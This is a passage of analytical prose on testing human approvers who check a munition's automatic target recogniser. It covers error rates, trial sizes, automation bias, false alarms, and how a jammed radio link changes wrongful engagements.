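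Suppose the approver, like the recogniser, would wrongly accept one object in 100. At those levels of agreement, both would be wrong on between one decision in 630 and one in 220. This rate is better than most of the results for a second recogniser, but still doesn't meet the munition's limit. The estimate may also be too favourable, because the people in that comparison judged the images without seeing a model's answer. An approver sees an object that the munition has already labelled as a target, and may defer to the label, especially after hundreds of correct proposals.

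No one can claim that a human approver is perfect, so the assessor needs to measure the share of this recogniser's wrongful proposals that approvers let through. The assessor can multiply that share by the recogniser's own rate of wrongful proposals, because the share already reflects any errors that the two have in common. A general test of eyesight or vehicle recognition would not measure that share.

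To show with 95% confidence that approvers stop at least 90% of wrongful proposals, a trial needs 29 wrongful proposals if the approvers stop them all, or 46 if they miss one. If one proposal in 100 is wrongful, 30 participants would each have to judge about a hundred proposals to encounter 29 wrongful ones between them. That is feasible, although the participants would know that nobody could die. Raising the proportion of wrongful proposals would shorten the trial, but people probably look more carefully when every fifth proposal is wrongful than when every hundredth is.

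The trial must also record the approver's needless vetoes, or false alarms. Salako and Muhammad describe the records that assessors need for an automatic checker in a car, and the same records would suit a human approver. They include the software version, the conditions and every input the checker received, and someone must decide the right answer by a rule fixed in advance, without relying on the checker's verdict.

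In service, the approver can stop an attack only while the radio link works. Suppose approvers stop 95% of the wrongful proposals they review, but jamming cuts the link for a fifth of decisions. If the munition attacks anyway when the link is down, approvers stop only 76% of wrongful proposals overall, and a recogniser that errs once in 100 decisions causes 2.4 wrongful engagements per thousand decisions. If the munition aborts whenever it loses the link, the rate is 0.4 per thousand, but the force gives up every attack during the jamming. The abort rule is simple enough to support a strong claim of perfection, provided that the munition can reliably tell when the link has failed.
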